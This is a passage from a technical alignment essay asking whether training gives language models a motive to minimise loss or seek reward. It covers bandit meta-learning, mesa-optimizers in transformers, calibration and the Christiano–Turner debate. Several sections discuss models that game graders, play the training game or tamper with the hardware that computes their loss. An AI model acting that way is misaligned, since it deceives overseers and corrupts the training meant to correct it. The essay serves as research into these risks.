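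Llama-3.1-70B, a large base model, partly meets the condition in the second premise. It represents something close to its past loss, and this representation affects its predictions. The argument therefore cannot rely on the claim that predictors have no representation of loss that a desire could build on.

But a loss-motivated network has to compare the expected losses of possible outputs. Surprise measures the loss on a past token, which no new output can change. Entropy gives the expected loss of only the output the network is about to produce, which is 1.03 in the coffee example. To decide against giving "pot" a probability of 0.99 and the other two tokens 0.005 each, the network would have to work out that the expected loss would be 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 5.3 = 3.7. None of these experiments found such a comparison.

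The effect that G. and Lindsey found is expected if the model uses surprise as evidence about the text, since a good predictor becomes less certain after an unexpected token. But the effect doesn't rule out a desire for low loss. A network with that desire would also become less certain, because reporting its real uncertainty minimizes its expected loss.

Researchers could get better evidence by running the earlier bug test on a base model. In that test, the training program scores every coffee sentence as though the next token were "pot". As a control, they could tell the model that the bug affects only some other model. A network that was just continuing a document about a bug should respond similarly to both prompts. If the network raised the probability of "pot" only when told that the bug affected its own score, and stopped doing so when researchers removed its representation of expected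 loss, that would be good evidence of a motive.

No one seems to have published such a test on a base model, although some studies come close. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) measures whether a model prepares information at one position that only helps its predictions at later ones. Such preparation does not require a desire for low loss, because the gradient from a later loss flows back to earlier positions and can produce it directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) asks base models to choose between courses of action, such as whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the AI's own values. It averages over several prompts and both orders of the answers, because a particular wording could make a model favor whichever answer came first. A test for loss motivation would need the same precaution.

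## Learned inner algorithms that reduce an error or pursue a reward

Training can give a network an inner algorithm, a procedure for learning or searching that runs while the weights stay fixed. In some networks, this algorithm raises the network's reward or lowers an error, although the rule that trained the network does not represent a goal. Such algorithms are the most serious challenge to the claim that training cannot produce a desire for low loss, but no one has shown that a base model chooses outputs by their expected loss.

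### A bandit whose arms swap

The writer Gwern put this objection to Turner using a two-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two arms, each of which gives a reward with its own probability. Gwern starts with a network that has no input and trains with REINFORCE. Only the left arm gives a reward, so the updates make the network more and more likely to choose left. If training then stops and someone swaps the arms, the network keeps choosing left, because no information about the rewards can reach it. Even if training resumes, the network needs many updates to undo the old habit before it switches. This network fits Turner's account well, since reward shaped its behavior but it does not pursue reward.

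The second network is recurrent, so it carries activations from one pull to the next, and it receives its past rewards as input. It trains with the same rule, on games in which the arms sometimes swap. After training, its weights are frozen. When the arms swap again, it pulls the old arm perhaps five times, gets nothing, and abruptly moves to the other one.

A number like five could come from a simple calculation of odds. Suppose the good arm gives a reward three times in four and the bad arm once in four, so a failure is three times as likely if the arms have swapped. If the odds of a swap start at 1 to 100, four failures in a row raise them to 81 to 100, and a fifth raises them to 243 to 100. A player who pulls whichever arm is more likely to be the good one therefore switches after the fifth failure.

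Gwern argues that restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods, as Turner does, does not meet this objection, because the restriction applies to the training rule and not to what the rule produces. REINFORCE contains no model of the game, but it can train a network that behaves as if it had one. Gwern also gives the example of evolution, which produced people who can plan even though it cannot plan itself.

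### Experiments with frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, had already trained networks like Gwern's second one. In their first experiment, a recurrent network with 48 units played 20,000 training games, each with 100 pulls and new payout probabilities. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new games. The best networks did better than two standard bandit algorithms but worse than the optimal method. When they removed only the reward from the input, performance fell to chance.

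Another of their experiments resembles Gwern's swap. The payout probabilities changed during each game, slowly in some games and quickly in others, and the rewards were the only evidence of which kind of game it was. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to the network's choices. The fitted learning rate, which is how strongly the rule responds to the latest result, was higher in the games with fast changes. The network's weights were frozen, so its activity must have adjusted how quickly it learned.

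The network could also give up reward to get information. In a game with eleven arms, one of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave the best arm's number divided by ten, so a reward of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was best. A blind pull among the first ten gives (9 × 1 + 5)/10 = 1.4 on average, while the eleventh arm gives only 0.55. But each game had five pulls, and the trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times, which gives 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average.

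In the same year, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) proposed much the same method, in which slow training stores a fast learning algorithm in the weights of a recurrent network. *Learning to Learn in Two Armed Bandit Tasks* (2026) still uses two-armed bandits to study this effect because they are simple enough to show how the inner algorithm develops.

### Does the bandit network want reward?

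Unlike the network without inputs, the recurrent network passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because it chooses differently when the effects of its choices change. In that sense, a policy gradient has produced something that pursues reward.

A simple algorithm inside the network could produce this behavior, though. In the calculation above, every failure multiplies the odds of a swap by three and every success divides them by three. A running count of failures minus successes, with a rule to change arms when it reaches five, is therefore nearly enough. Gwern gives a similar one-line rule and notes that it could replace the network with a tiny fraction of the computation. The game with eleven arms also has a short solution. The informative arm was arm 11 in every game, so the network could have learned to pull it first and then pull the arm that its payout indicates.

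Commenters raised this objection on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post about later work by the same group. One called the result basic theory, since a player who can't see which arm is good has to rely on past results. Another said that a reward in the policy's input is just another observation. A third said the experiments gave no evidence about the network's internal structure, and so none about whether it searches. The reply was that researchers in this field see more than a habit of repeating the last winning arm, because the activations appear to track the quantities an ideal Bayesian player would need. But tracking those quantities is different from comparing possible actions by their expected reward.

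Feeding the frozen network false rewards would not settle the question. The network would presumably pull whichever arm produced a 1 at its input, but so would a player who trusted the display and only wanted to find the better arm. The same ambiguity arose with surprise, because a predictor can use surprise as evidence without wanting it to be low.

The bandit example does refute a general principle that someone might read into the credit-assignment argument, that a rule which only reinforces past actions can only produce habits. Training can strengthen a procedure that uses the reward signal, if the signal is in the input and using it helps. The remaining question is whether prediction training similarly strengthens procedures that use an error signal.

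### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The closest case is in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues. They trained transformers to predict the next element in sequences of numbers. In the simplest task, each element was a matrix times the previous element, plus a little noise. The matrix stayed fixed within a sequence, but the researchers drew a new one for every sequence, so to do well a network had to infer the matrix from the sequence rather than memorize one.

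Their hypothesis was that the transformer builds a temporary model of each sequence in its activations. This model has coefficients Φ, which predict each element from the one before. The layers adjust Φ to reduce its squared error on the elements so far:

L_t(Φ) = ½ × sum over t′ from 1 to t − 1 of ‖s_{t′+1} − Φ s_{t′}‖²,

where s_{t′} is element number t′. This is the inner objective. The outer objective is the transformer's own prediction error, averaged over all sequences, which ordinary training reduces by changing the weights.

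Their Proposition 1 states that one attention layer can take a gradient step on the inner objective. It assumes that every position already holds the current element s_t, the previous element, and a first prediction Φ₀s_t. For a layer without softmax, there are then weights that change the first prediction to

(Φ₀ − η∇L_t(Φ₀)) s_t,

which is the prediction after one gradient step of size η.

Take the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, in which each number is half the previous one. Φ is then a single coefficient. Let it start at 0, with a step size of 0.8. The sequence contains two pairs, 1 followed by 0.5 and 0.5 followed by 0.25, so the gradient is

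−(0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5) = −0.625.

The new coefficient is 0 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, so the next prediction is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, which is correct. The inner error falls from 0.156 to 0.

The attention layer reaches this answer without calculating the inner error, 0.156. It multiplies the current element, 0.25, by the first number in each pair, which gives attention weights of 0.25 and 0.125. It then multiplies each weight by the second number in the pair and by the step size, which gives 0.1 and 0.025, and adds the results to get 0.125. An algorithm can therefore reduce an error without representing the error's size, just as ordinary training uses only the gradient of the loss.

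### What the trained transformers learned

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer without softmax, its learned weights matched those in Proposition 1 almost exactly. The layer's error on new sequences settled at the level one gradient step achieves with the best step size and starting coefficients.

They also trained standard seven-layer transformers on the raw sequences. The first layer learned to copy the previous element into each position, which supplies the pairs that the proposition assumes and is also the first step of an induction head. As the sequence got longer, the transformer's error fell almost exactly as it does for seven steps of a multi-layer version of the algorithm. The researchers had tuned that version for low error, not for resemblance to the transformer. Probes also decoded the next element more accurately from later layers than from earlier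 ones. This evidence is weaker than a match between weights, because a different algorithm could produce similar errors and improve from layer to layer.

A further experiment shows how the inner objective can differ from the task. The trained transformers received a list of inputs, each followed by its correct output (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on). They could use these examples to predict new outputs, but only imperfectly. They had learned to relate every element to the next one, so they also tried to relate unrelated elements such as y₁ and x₂. A list of n examples contains n − 1 such false pairs, which made the predictions worse at first, before further examples improved them. The inner algorithm kept reducing the error that had been useful in training, even though a different error would have suited the new task better.

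The researchers call the algorithm a "mesa-optimizer", a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that does its own optimizing. They say that their sequences are very different from language, and that more work is needed to find out whether the same thing happens outside controlled settings.

### When training finds the algorithm

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that training can produce this algorithm, not just that suitable weights exist. Their proof covers one attention layer without softmax, trained with infinitely small steps on noiseless sequences in which each coordinate's magnitude stays constant. It assumes that the weights start in a simple diagonal pattern and that the first element of each sequence meets a condition, which holds, for example, if its coordinates are drawn independently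 from a normal distribution with mean zero. Under these conditions, training converges to a layer that takes one gradient step on the inner objective, starting from coefficients of zero.

In the proof, training changes only two numbers, a and b, whose product sets the size of the inner step. They grow according to

da/dτ = b(c₂ − c₁ab) and db/dτ = a(c₂ − c₁ab),

where τ is training time and c₁ and c₂ depend on the data. These equations have the same form as those for the two-weight path v·u, so the inner algorithm never forms if a and b both start at 0. It grows if either is slightly positive, because a slightly larger inner step lowers the outer loss. Credit assignment thus builds this small optimizer in the same way as any other circuit.

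The resulting algorithm can predict badly. One gradient step multiplies the correct prediction by the step size times the squared size of the elements. When the first elements come from a standard normal distribution and the sequences are long, training settles on a step size equal to the average fourth power of a coordinate divided by its average sixth power, or 3/15 = 0.2. The layer then predicts 0.2 × 1² = 0.2 times the correct value for a coordinate of size 1, and 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 times the correct value for one of size 3. Because the average squared size is 1, the prediction is on average a fifth of the correct value. If each sequence instead has a single nonzero coordinate, always of the same size, one step size works for every sequence and the predictions become correct.

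Zheng and colleagues proved that training does not end at plain gradient descent when every sequence starts with the same element, a vector of ones. In their simulations, it seemed to end at a variant that takes different steps in different directions. The data therefore determine whether gradient descent emerges and how well it works, even in a network this simple.

### Inner algorithms since 2024

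Recent work on in-context reinforcement learning studies how a network with frozen weights can improve its decisions as its history gets longer. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained simplified transformers to estimate how much reward would follow from a given state, and compared two outer training methods. Monte Carlo training corrects an estimate toward the total reward that followed, while temporal-difference training corrects it toward the next reward plus the estimate for the next state. Both methods produced nearly the same weights, and the transformer learned to do temporal-difference learning on its context even when it was trained with Monte Carlo.

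*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) studies the same kind of learning in transformers with softmax attention, and also describes the inner update as emerging rather than imitating the outer one. According to *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), performance often improves with more context even on tasks quite different from those in training, though there is little theory for networks trained with reinforcement learning. The important result for the argument about loss is that the inner and outer methods differ. An inner algorithm takes whatever form helps with the training tasks, so there is no general reason for its objective to copy the outer loss.

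Engineers also build inner learning into networks on purpose. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) describes layers that contain a small model and train it during use, taking a gradient step on an inner loss for each new piece of input. In *ParaTTT* (2026), the small model receives one vector computed from a token and learns to reconstruct another vector computed from the same token. What it learns is lost at the end of the sequence, because the temporary part of its weights starts from zero for each sequence.

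In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) use layers that find the best possible coefficients at every token instead of taking one gradient step. They trained language models of up to a billion weights with these layers. The models predicted text better than transformers of otherwise identical design, but the transformers were better at recalling details from the context. Most layers that learn during use have an inner target that is only loosely related to prediction. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces that target with the network's own activations at the next position, which brings the inner error closer to the error in predicting the text.

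These layers make a useful comparison because their designers specified the inner loss explicitly, and the network reduces it at every token. In practice, this process works as a kind of memory of the text so far. Nobody has reported such a model trying to lower its inner loss except by updating its temporary weights.

### Changing the model or changing the text

There are two ways to lower the inner error in the number sequence: finding a better coefficient and making the sequence easier to predict. For example, making the next number 0 would make every later number 0 too, and any coefficient would predict those numbers perfectly.

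The inner algorithm can reduce its error only by changing Φ, because its gradient is the rate at which the error changes with Φ while the numbers in the sequence stay fixed. No part of it calculates how the error would change if the network gave a different output. During pretraining, teacher forcing also prevents the network's outputs from changing the sequence. When a model generates its own text, its outputs become its later inputs, so a network that wanted a low inner error might write zeros. None of the experiments described here found such behavior.

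The inner error also differs from the training loss. It measures how well a temporary model fits earlier parts of one sequence, and the network discards that model when the sequence ends. The training loss measures the network's final output. Training keeps the inner algorithm because reducing the inner error usually improves that output, which can happen even if the network doesn't represent the training loss.

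### What takes the place of reward for a predictor

One reply to Gwern is that the recurrent bandit network pursues reward only because reward is in its input. The experiments support this, since the networks played at chance without that input. It is then unclear what a text predictor would have in its place.

Wang and colleagues based their method on earlier work with supervised learning, in which a recurrent network received the correct answer to the previous step at each new step. A text predictor gets the same information from the correct tokens. A correct token is more informative than a reward, which only measures how well one arm did, and it also lets the predictor estimate how surprising the token was.

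| | What the input reveals about past results | What changes from one game or text to another | Do outputs affect later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit network without inputs | Nothing | Nothing until the swap | No |
| Recurrent bandit network | Its rewards | Which arm pays | Yes |
| Text predictor in pretraining | The correct tokens | The text, but not how the program scores it | No |

Some text does contain rewards, and a predictor can learn to use them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a game in which it chose left or right twice and then received points, with instructions to maximize them. Over 30 rounds, it often found the best choices. A model in which the player weighs both immediate and later rewards fitted Llama's choices better than one in which the player weighs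 only immediate rewards. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error, the gap between an old estimate of future reward and the corrected one. When the researchers switched this feature off, Llama played worse.

The researchers emphasize that Llama had learned only to predict the next token. Next-token training can therefore produce a network that runs a reward-seeking algorithm when the text requires one. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) studies a more direct case, in which a transformer is trained with cross-entropy to predict actions from histories of actions and rewards. In Llama's game, however, the points were not the model's prediction loss, and the instruction to maximize them came from the prompt. Demircan and colleagues also found similar error signals when Llama was only predicting the next item in a random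 walk, with no rewards, so such signals can serve ordinary prediction.

For a predictor to pursue its loss as the bandit network pursues reward, it would also need something to learn about how its outputs affect the loss. In the bandit, the best arm changes from game to game, and the network can find out which arm it is only from the rewards. If the left arm had given the reward in every training game, even a recurrent network with a reward input could have done perfectly by always pulling left, and no update would have favored using the input. Pretraining resembles that case because the scoring rule is the same for every text, so a network never has to find out from the context how its outputs will be scored.

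Developers could deliberately make it useful for a network to read its own loss. Suppose the training program scored half of all documents normally and the other half as though the next token were always "pot", and gave the network its recorded loss after each token. In the coffee example, where the real next token is "mug", a recorded loss of 1.61 would indicate normal scoring and 1.20 would indicate altered scoring. A network could lower its average loss by reading this number and then putting nearly all its probability on "pot" in the altered documents. Gradient steps would favor any circuit that began to do this, producing a network much like Gwern's second one. Ordinary pretraining does not supply the recorded loss or vary the scoring.

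## The third premise: whether aiming at low loss improves predictions

Ordinary pretraining never shows a network its loss, but the network could still estimate the loss of an output. By the third premise, a gradient step strengthens a motive built on such estimates only if the motive improves the predictions. Comparing two networks that model the text equally well shows whether it would. One computes probabilities for the next token and outputs them. The other computes the same probabilities, uses them to estimate the loss of each possible output, and picks the output with the lowest estimated loss.

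### The output with the lowest expected loss

Suppose the next token is "mug" with probability 0.7 and "cup" with probability 0.3. Write p for these true probabilities and q for the ones a network outputs. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p ln q = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the true distribution, which does not depend on the output q. KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is the divergence, which measures how far the output is from the truth. The divergence is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 implies that −KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0, with equality only when q = p. The output with the lowest expected loss is therefore the true distribution p.

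| Output for "mug" and "cup" | Entropy | Divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 |

A network doesn't have access to the true probabilities, so it has to use its own estimates. If those are 0.7 and 0.3, the same calculation gives 0.7 and 0.3 as the best output. The network without the motive outputs those numbers anyway. Both networks get the same loss whatever token comes next, so training on that loss doesn't favor the one with the motive. The motive also requires an extra step of computation, which only returns the numbers it started from.

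This result depends on the scoring rule. Losses that reward honest probabilities are called proper, and cross-entropy is one of them. If training instead scored a network by the probability it gave to the correct token, an honest forecast would average 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while putting all the probability on "mug" would average 0.7. A network that aimed at that score would beat one that reported its beliefs. The same is true of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, where a model that always answers "mug" gets more reward on average than one that samples from its beliefs.

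### Mistaken beliefs

A desire for low loss does not help a network correct its wrong beliefs. Suppose the network gives "mug" a probability of 0.7 when "mug" actually comes next only 60% of the time. Its average loss is then 0.696, but would be 0.673 if it gave 0.6. Because the network believes the probability is 0.7, it also expects 0.7 to give the lowest loss, so wanting low loss gives it no reason to change its prediction. Ordinary training corrects the error because the average gradient on the score of "mug" is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so gradient steps lower the score until the probability is 0.6.

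*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for whole answers, grouped by meaning so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. A model that is 70% confident in its top answer but right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by about 0.64 and rescaling, which lowers its confidence to 60%. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, exactly when no correction based only on its confidence can lower its expected loss. A circuit that adjusts the output based only on the model's confidence therefore can't improve a calibrated model's expected loss, whether or not the circuit amounts to a motive.

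Training is less certain to produce the honest forecast, even though that forecast has the lowest expected loss of all possible outputs. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that training searches a restricted family of predictors, which is unlikely to contain the truth. They show that predictions will still be approximately calibrated if they meet a weaker condition, which is that no smooth adjustment can reduce the loss by much. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining roughly meets such a condition, because it would otherwise leave easy improvements unused.

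Their experiments fit the assumption. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models of up to 72 billion weights, sampling 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion weights. Many post-trained models were overconfident, as one would expect if they were rewarded for correct answers. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and the version fine-tuned with cross-entropy were better calibrated than the version trained on preferences.

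A calibrated model can still predict badly, though. One that ignored the text and always gave "mug" its overall frequency would be calibrated on "mug". To predict better, it would need to know more about the text, and a desire for low loss would not give it that knowledge.

One detail of the theory favors the other side, because to correct its confidence in an answer, a model needs some estimate of that confidence before it writes the first word. To test for this, Nakkiran and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 base models a little extra training to predict the distribution of their own answers to school mathematics problems. Models that learned this easily tended to be better calibrated. Pretraining may therefore encourage a kind of self-knowledge that a model aiming at low loss could use, although estimating confidence does not involve comparing possible outputs.

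### Limits of the honest-forecast argument

The calculation assumed that a network can output any probabilities. Suppose its estimate for "mug" were 0.7 but it could output only 0.5 or 0.9. Both are equally far from 0.7, but their expected losses are 0.693 and 0.765, so a network that compared expected losses would output 0.5, while one that chose by distance alone might output 0.9. Real networks have limits like this, since no finite network can represent every distribution. But training already measures the loss of whatever the network outputs, so it can teach the network to favor 0.5 on such texts without the network itself comparing expected losses.

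The calculation also assumed that the network had finished working out its beliefs. A network with limited computation has to choose what to work out. Suppose it starts by giving each of two tokens a probability of 0.5. Looking back at where the scene takes place would change the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, for an expected loss of 0.611. Looking back at what the character usually drinks from would change them to 0.9 and 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.325. If the network can do only one of these, the second is better, and here comparing expected losses would change the prediction.

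In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues say that a capable predictor would have to manage its internal resources, among other things. They worry that a model that does this well might conclude that the rest of the world is also a resource, and start to reorganize it to help with its predictions.

This looks like the most plausible way for a loss motive to earn credit in pretraining. But training could instill a habit of checking what characters usually drink from, and a network would need a general method only for texts where no such habit fits. The general method need not involve loss either. If a forecaster reports its actual beliefs, its expected loss equals the entropy of those beliefs, so a procedure for reducing uncertainty about the text as much as possible would make the same choices as one for reducing expected loss.

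### The error that is left

The expected loss of an output depends on how likely each token is, so a network must have those probabilities before it can calculate the loss. By then it could connect them directly to its output. If it does, gradient descent cannot reinforce a more elaborate mechanism, such as a desire for low loss, for removing the same error.

Suppose a network's output is a + b, where a comes from its model of the text and b from a loss-directed computation. The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, so gradient descent pushes each part with strength 1 − a − b. At the start, when both are 0, each gets a push of 1. If a has already reached 0.9 while b is still 0, b gets a push of only 0.1.

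The later part gains even less if each part is a path with two equal weights, like the path v·u. A gradient step then multiplies all four weights by the same factor, so the ratio between the two contributions never changes. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.01 when both start to grow, they end at about 0.989 and 0.011. If they had started equal, each would have ended at 0.5. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer dynamics" in reinforcement learning, where the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first.

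A computation that forms early may not survive. In the modular-addition experiments, the circuit that added angles came to dominate long after the network had memorized its training examples. A late computation also gets full credit for removing any error that earlier ones cannot. The timing argument therefore shows that a loss motive would get little credit for duplicating the text model, but it doesn't settle whether the motive could do something the text model cannot.

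### Christiano's objection

Christiano objected to Turner that a policy of choosing actions for their expected reward will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task. The two do equally well where reward and task agree, and the first does better where they differ. Christiano accepts that gradient descent won't always find the best policy. But he argues that if one model gets a lower loss than another, that is a strong initial reason to expect training to produce the lower-loss model, and anyone who expects otherwise should explain why.

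The researcher Ajeya Cotra makes the same point in an appendix on the blog Cold Takes. She argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to "play the training game", or do whatever training rewards, is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. She would want to see researchers predict such failures correctly many times before relying on one.

The size of the advantage depends on how often the reward fails to match correct performance of the task. Suppose a grader makes a mistake on 5% of tasks, rewarding a wrong answer and rejecting the right one. A model that always does the task correctly earns 0.95 on average, while one that predicts the grader earns 1. Training can strengthen predicting the grader because it earns 0.05 more. Christiano expects such differences to be normal, and calls a reward that matches the task perfectly in practice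 "an extremely strong condition".

Next-token prediction comes close to meeting that condition, because predictions are scored against the text. If a page contains a spelling mistake or a false claim, a good model of the page gives it a suitable probability. A network that aimed at truth or correct grammar would do worse than one that aimed at low loss, just as the conscientious worker does worse than the model that predicts the grader. A network that aimed only to model the text would not have this disadvantage. Applied to loss, Christiano's objection is a good reason to expect training to remove aims that conflict with prediction, but it does not favor a loss motive over plain prediction.

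Turner answers in *Reward is not the optimization target* that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always goes with it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) generalizes this to "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for" and concludes that several quite different motives can do equally well in training. Other factors, such as how simple a motive is or how quickly a network can act on it, then affect which one develops.

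Turner's answer depends on how closely reward is correlated with success at the task. If the grader errs 5% of the time, training can reinforce a reward motive differently from a task motive, and the answer fails in exactly the cases Christiano has in mind. The answer is much stronger for pretraining, where low loss and honest prediction go together on every example.

Turner also doubts that a lower loss is as informative about the outcome of training as Christiano thinks. In a later exchange with Evan Hubinger, Turner criticized people for imagining an algorithm, reasoning informally that it would get a lower loss, and concluding that gradient descent would produce it. Developers often stop training while the loss could still fall. A network trained on a larger network's outputs can also reach a substantially lower loss than the same network trained from scratch until it stops improving,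 so ordinary training misses solutions that the network could represent. Hubinger replied that a model does not have to think about training to do well at it. Hubinger prefers to assume good performance and ask which algorithm would be the easiest way to produce it. Since the two networks at the start of this section perform equally well, the answer depends on which is simpler.

### A goal that is almost free

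Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that prediction is an unusually simple goal. They measure a goal's complexity by how much a network has to specify beyond a good model of the world. Satisfying human preferences would still be complicated by this measure, because the network would need to locate those preferences among everything else in its world model. For a text predictor, nearly all the difficulty is in modeling the world, and they consider the remaining instruction to minimize cross-entropy "almost trivial to encode". The network also has to specify where its data come from, which makes the goal somewhat more complex.

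This weakens the point about the extra step. The network may also need little new machinery for that step, since predicting human writing already requires it to model people who compare options and make plans. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest that gradient descent could repurpose this machinery to give the model goals of its own, especially during later reinforcement learning.

But a goal that adds little complexity does not necessarily improve predictions. They were also asking a different question, whether a predictor would be more complex than a deceptive agent with some simple long-term goal. Their simple prediction goal covers both a model that outputs whatever its source would show next and an agent that searches for the output with the lowest loss, so it gives little reason to expect one over the other.

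A more direct argument for the motive is that it applies across tasks. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a collection of narrow habits fails when a model meets a new kind of task. If the model knows which actions would earn reward there, the update strengthens whatever general motive led it to use that knowledge.

For a predictor, though, working out which output would get a low loss is the same as working out the probabilities of the next token. A network that has computed those probabilities can output them directly. The rule "output what you expect to come next" covers every kind of text, including new kinds, and doesn't refer to loss. A desire for low loss would have the advantage of generality over a collection of separate habits, but not over this rule.

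*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of the competition. The model tracks how often a system reasons about its reward, with separate skill levels for attempts with and without such reasoning. Its equations resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which a type's share p grows at a rate of p(1 − p) times its advantage. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with higher skill and the alternative doesn't catch up quickly, or if its skill improves much faster. Across many environments, it can win from a much smaller initial share, provided that what it learns in one carries over well to the others.

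Pretraining text is about as varied as training data can be, but that variety would have the same effect only if a loss motive already had an advantage over plain prediction for it to multiply. If the two always give the same output, the advantage is 0 and their shares don't change. A commenter on the model wanted it to include a drawback to reward-seeking as well, and suggested that reward-seeking which merely draws on ordinary skill in each environment would not help enough to outweigh it. The same would apply to a loss motive that drew on the text model.

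Training might even remove such a motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that circuitry a model never needs in training could atrophy, such as reasoning that leads a model to pursue reward only as a means to a further end. A loss comparison that always returned the honest forecast would be similarly redundant if the model's beliefs also had a direct path to the output, and weight decay would tend to shrink it. If the comparison were the only path, removing it would ruin the predictions, so training would keep it. So the order in which the pieces form matters here too.

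### Knowledge of the training data

A network can sometimes predict better by using information about how its training data were collected. Suppose ten web pages open with the same sentence. Nine are copies of one article, and the tenth quotes the sentence and then discusses it. On the raw web, the article's next sentence follows with probability 0.9. If developers removed duplicates before training, one copy and the discussion remain, so the right probability is 0.5. A network that assigns 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.20 on this choice, while one that accounts for the removal of duplicates and assigns 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69.

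Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues list other cases where a predictor would benefit from understanding its own situation. It could model how people selected the data, use its knowledge of its own structure to predict other AI systems or papers on machine learning, and recognize any of its own earlier outputs that appear in the training text. They think such knowledge matters much less in pretraining than in reinforcement learning, but expect it to eventually become the most efficient source of further improvement. Jacob Pfau, commenting on their post, expected the benefit to grow as developers clean their data more strictly.

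The removal of duplicates does make it useful for a predictor to represent its training process. But it is a fact about where the text comes from, like the year of publication, and a network can use it without a desire for low loss. Knowing it would give the network part of what such a desire requires, but adding the desire would not improve the network's predictions.

### Where the two networks would part

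The two networks differ only when the honest forecast is not the output with the lowest loss, or when something besides the current forecast affects the loss. The text predictor below models a fixed source of text, and the loss-motivated network cares about whatever loss is at stake.

| Situation | Network that models the text | Loss-motivated network |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt reveals that the program now scores outputs in an unusual way | Keeps its forecast | Follows the new scoring |
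| The prompt could not have come from the training data | Predicts what its source would show | May assume that it is in training, and predict what a training example like this would contain |
| A worse prediction now would make later text easier | Keeps its forecast | Gives the worse prediction, if it cares about later loss |
| Changing the world would make text easier to predict | Does nothing about it | Changes the world, if it can and cares about later loss |

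These situations almost never arise in ordinary pretraining. The scoring stays the same, the prompts all come from the training data, and teacher forcing keeps the network's outputs from changing the text. Unusual scoring throughout training would not distinguish the two networks either, because gradient steps would teach both to follow it.

Christiano made a compatible remark about imitation training, in which a model learns to match given examples. When a loss depends on the results of a model's actions, the model may come to target the hardware and code that compute the loss, because interfering with them can lower it. In imitation training, Christiano sees nothing special about the physical loss and does not expect gradient descent to select policies that act on the world to change it. Pretraining is imitation of text, so a desire for a low recorded number loses the main advantage it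 might have had. Christiano still thinks gradient descent could plausibly find a system that reasons explicitly about how to get a low loss.

The advantage can return after pretraining. Once developers train a language model on rewards, its outputs determine what it reads next, and its graders make mistakes. A model that thinks about how its grader works can therefore get more reward than one that simply does the task. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) warns that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

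## Evidence from reinforcement learning on language models

Base models learn about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning during pretraining, so when reinforcement learning begins, they already have the concept that a reward-directed motive would need. Mistakes by the graders can then allow such a motive to increase a model's reward. Reinforcement learning on language models is therefore the closest test of what happens when the conditions in the credit-assignment argument are met.

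### The timing argument and its withdrawal

Turner once had another reason to doubt that training would produce reward-seekers. Reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, so a system probably has to start pursuing reward early, before other motives take hold, for reward to become its main goal. But early in training the system has not yet learned about reward, so it has no reward-directed thoughts to strengthen. People seem to fit this pattern, since they value friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

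Turner no longer endorses this argument, which came from picturing a robot that learns from scratch while someone presses a reward button. A language model is already "literate" when reinforcement learning begins, and understands what reward is and what it would mean to optimize it. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur in the first batch of training, and an update can strengthen them. When he made the argument, Turner noted that starting from a pretrained language model would change the initial computations in ways that still needed to be analyzed.

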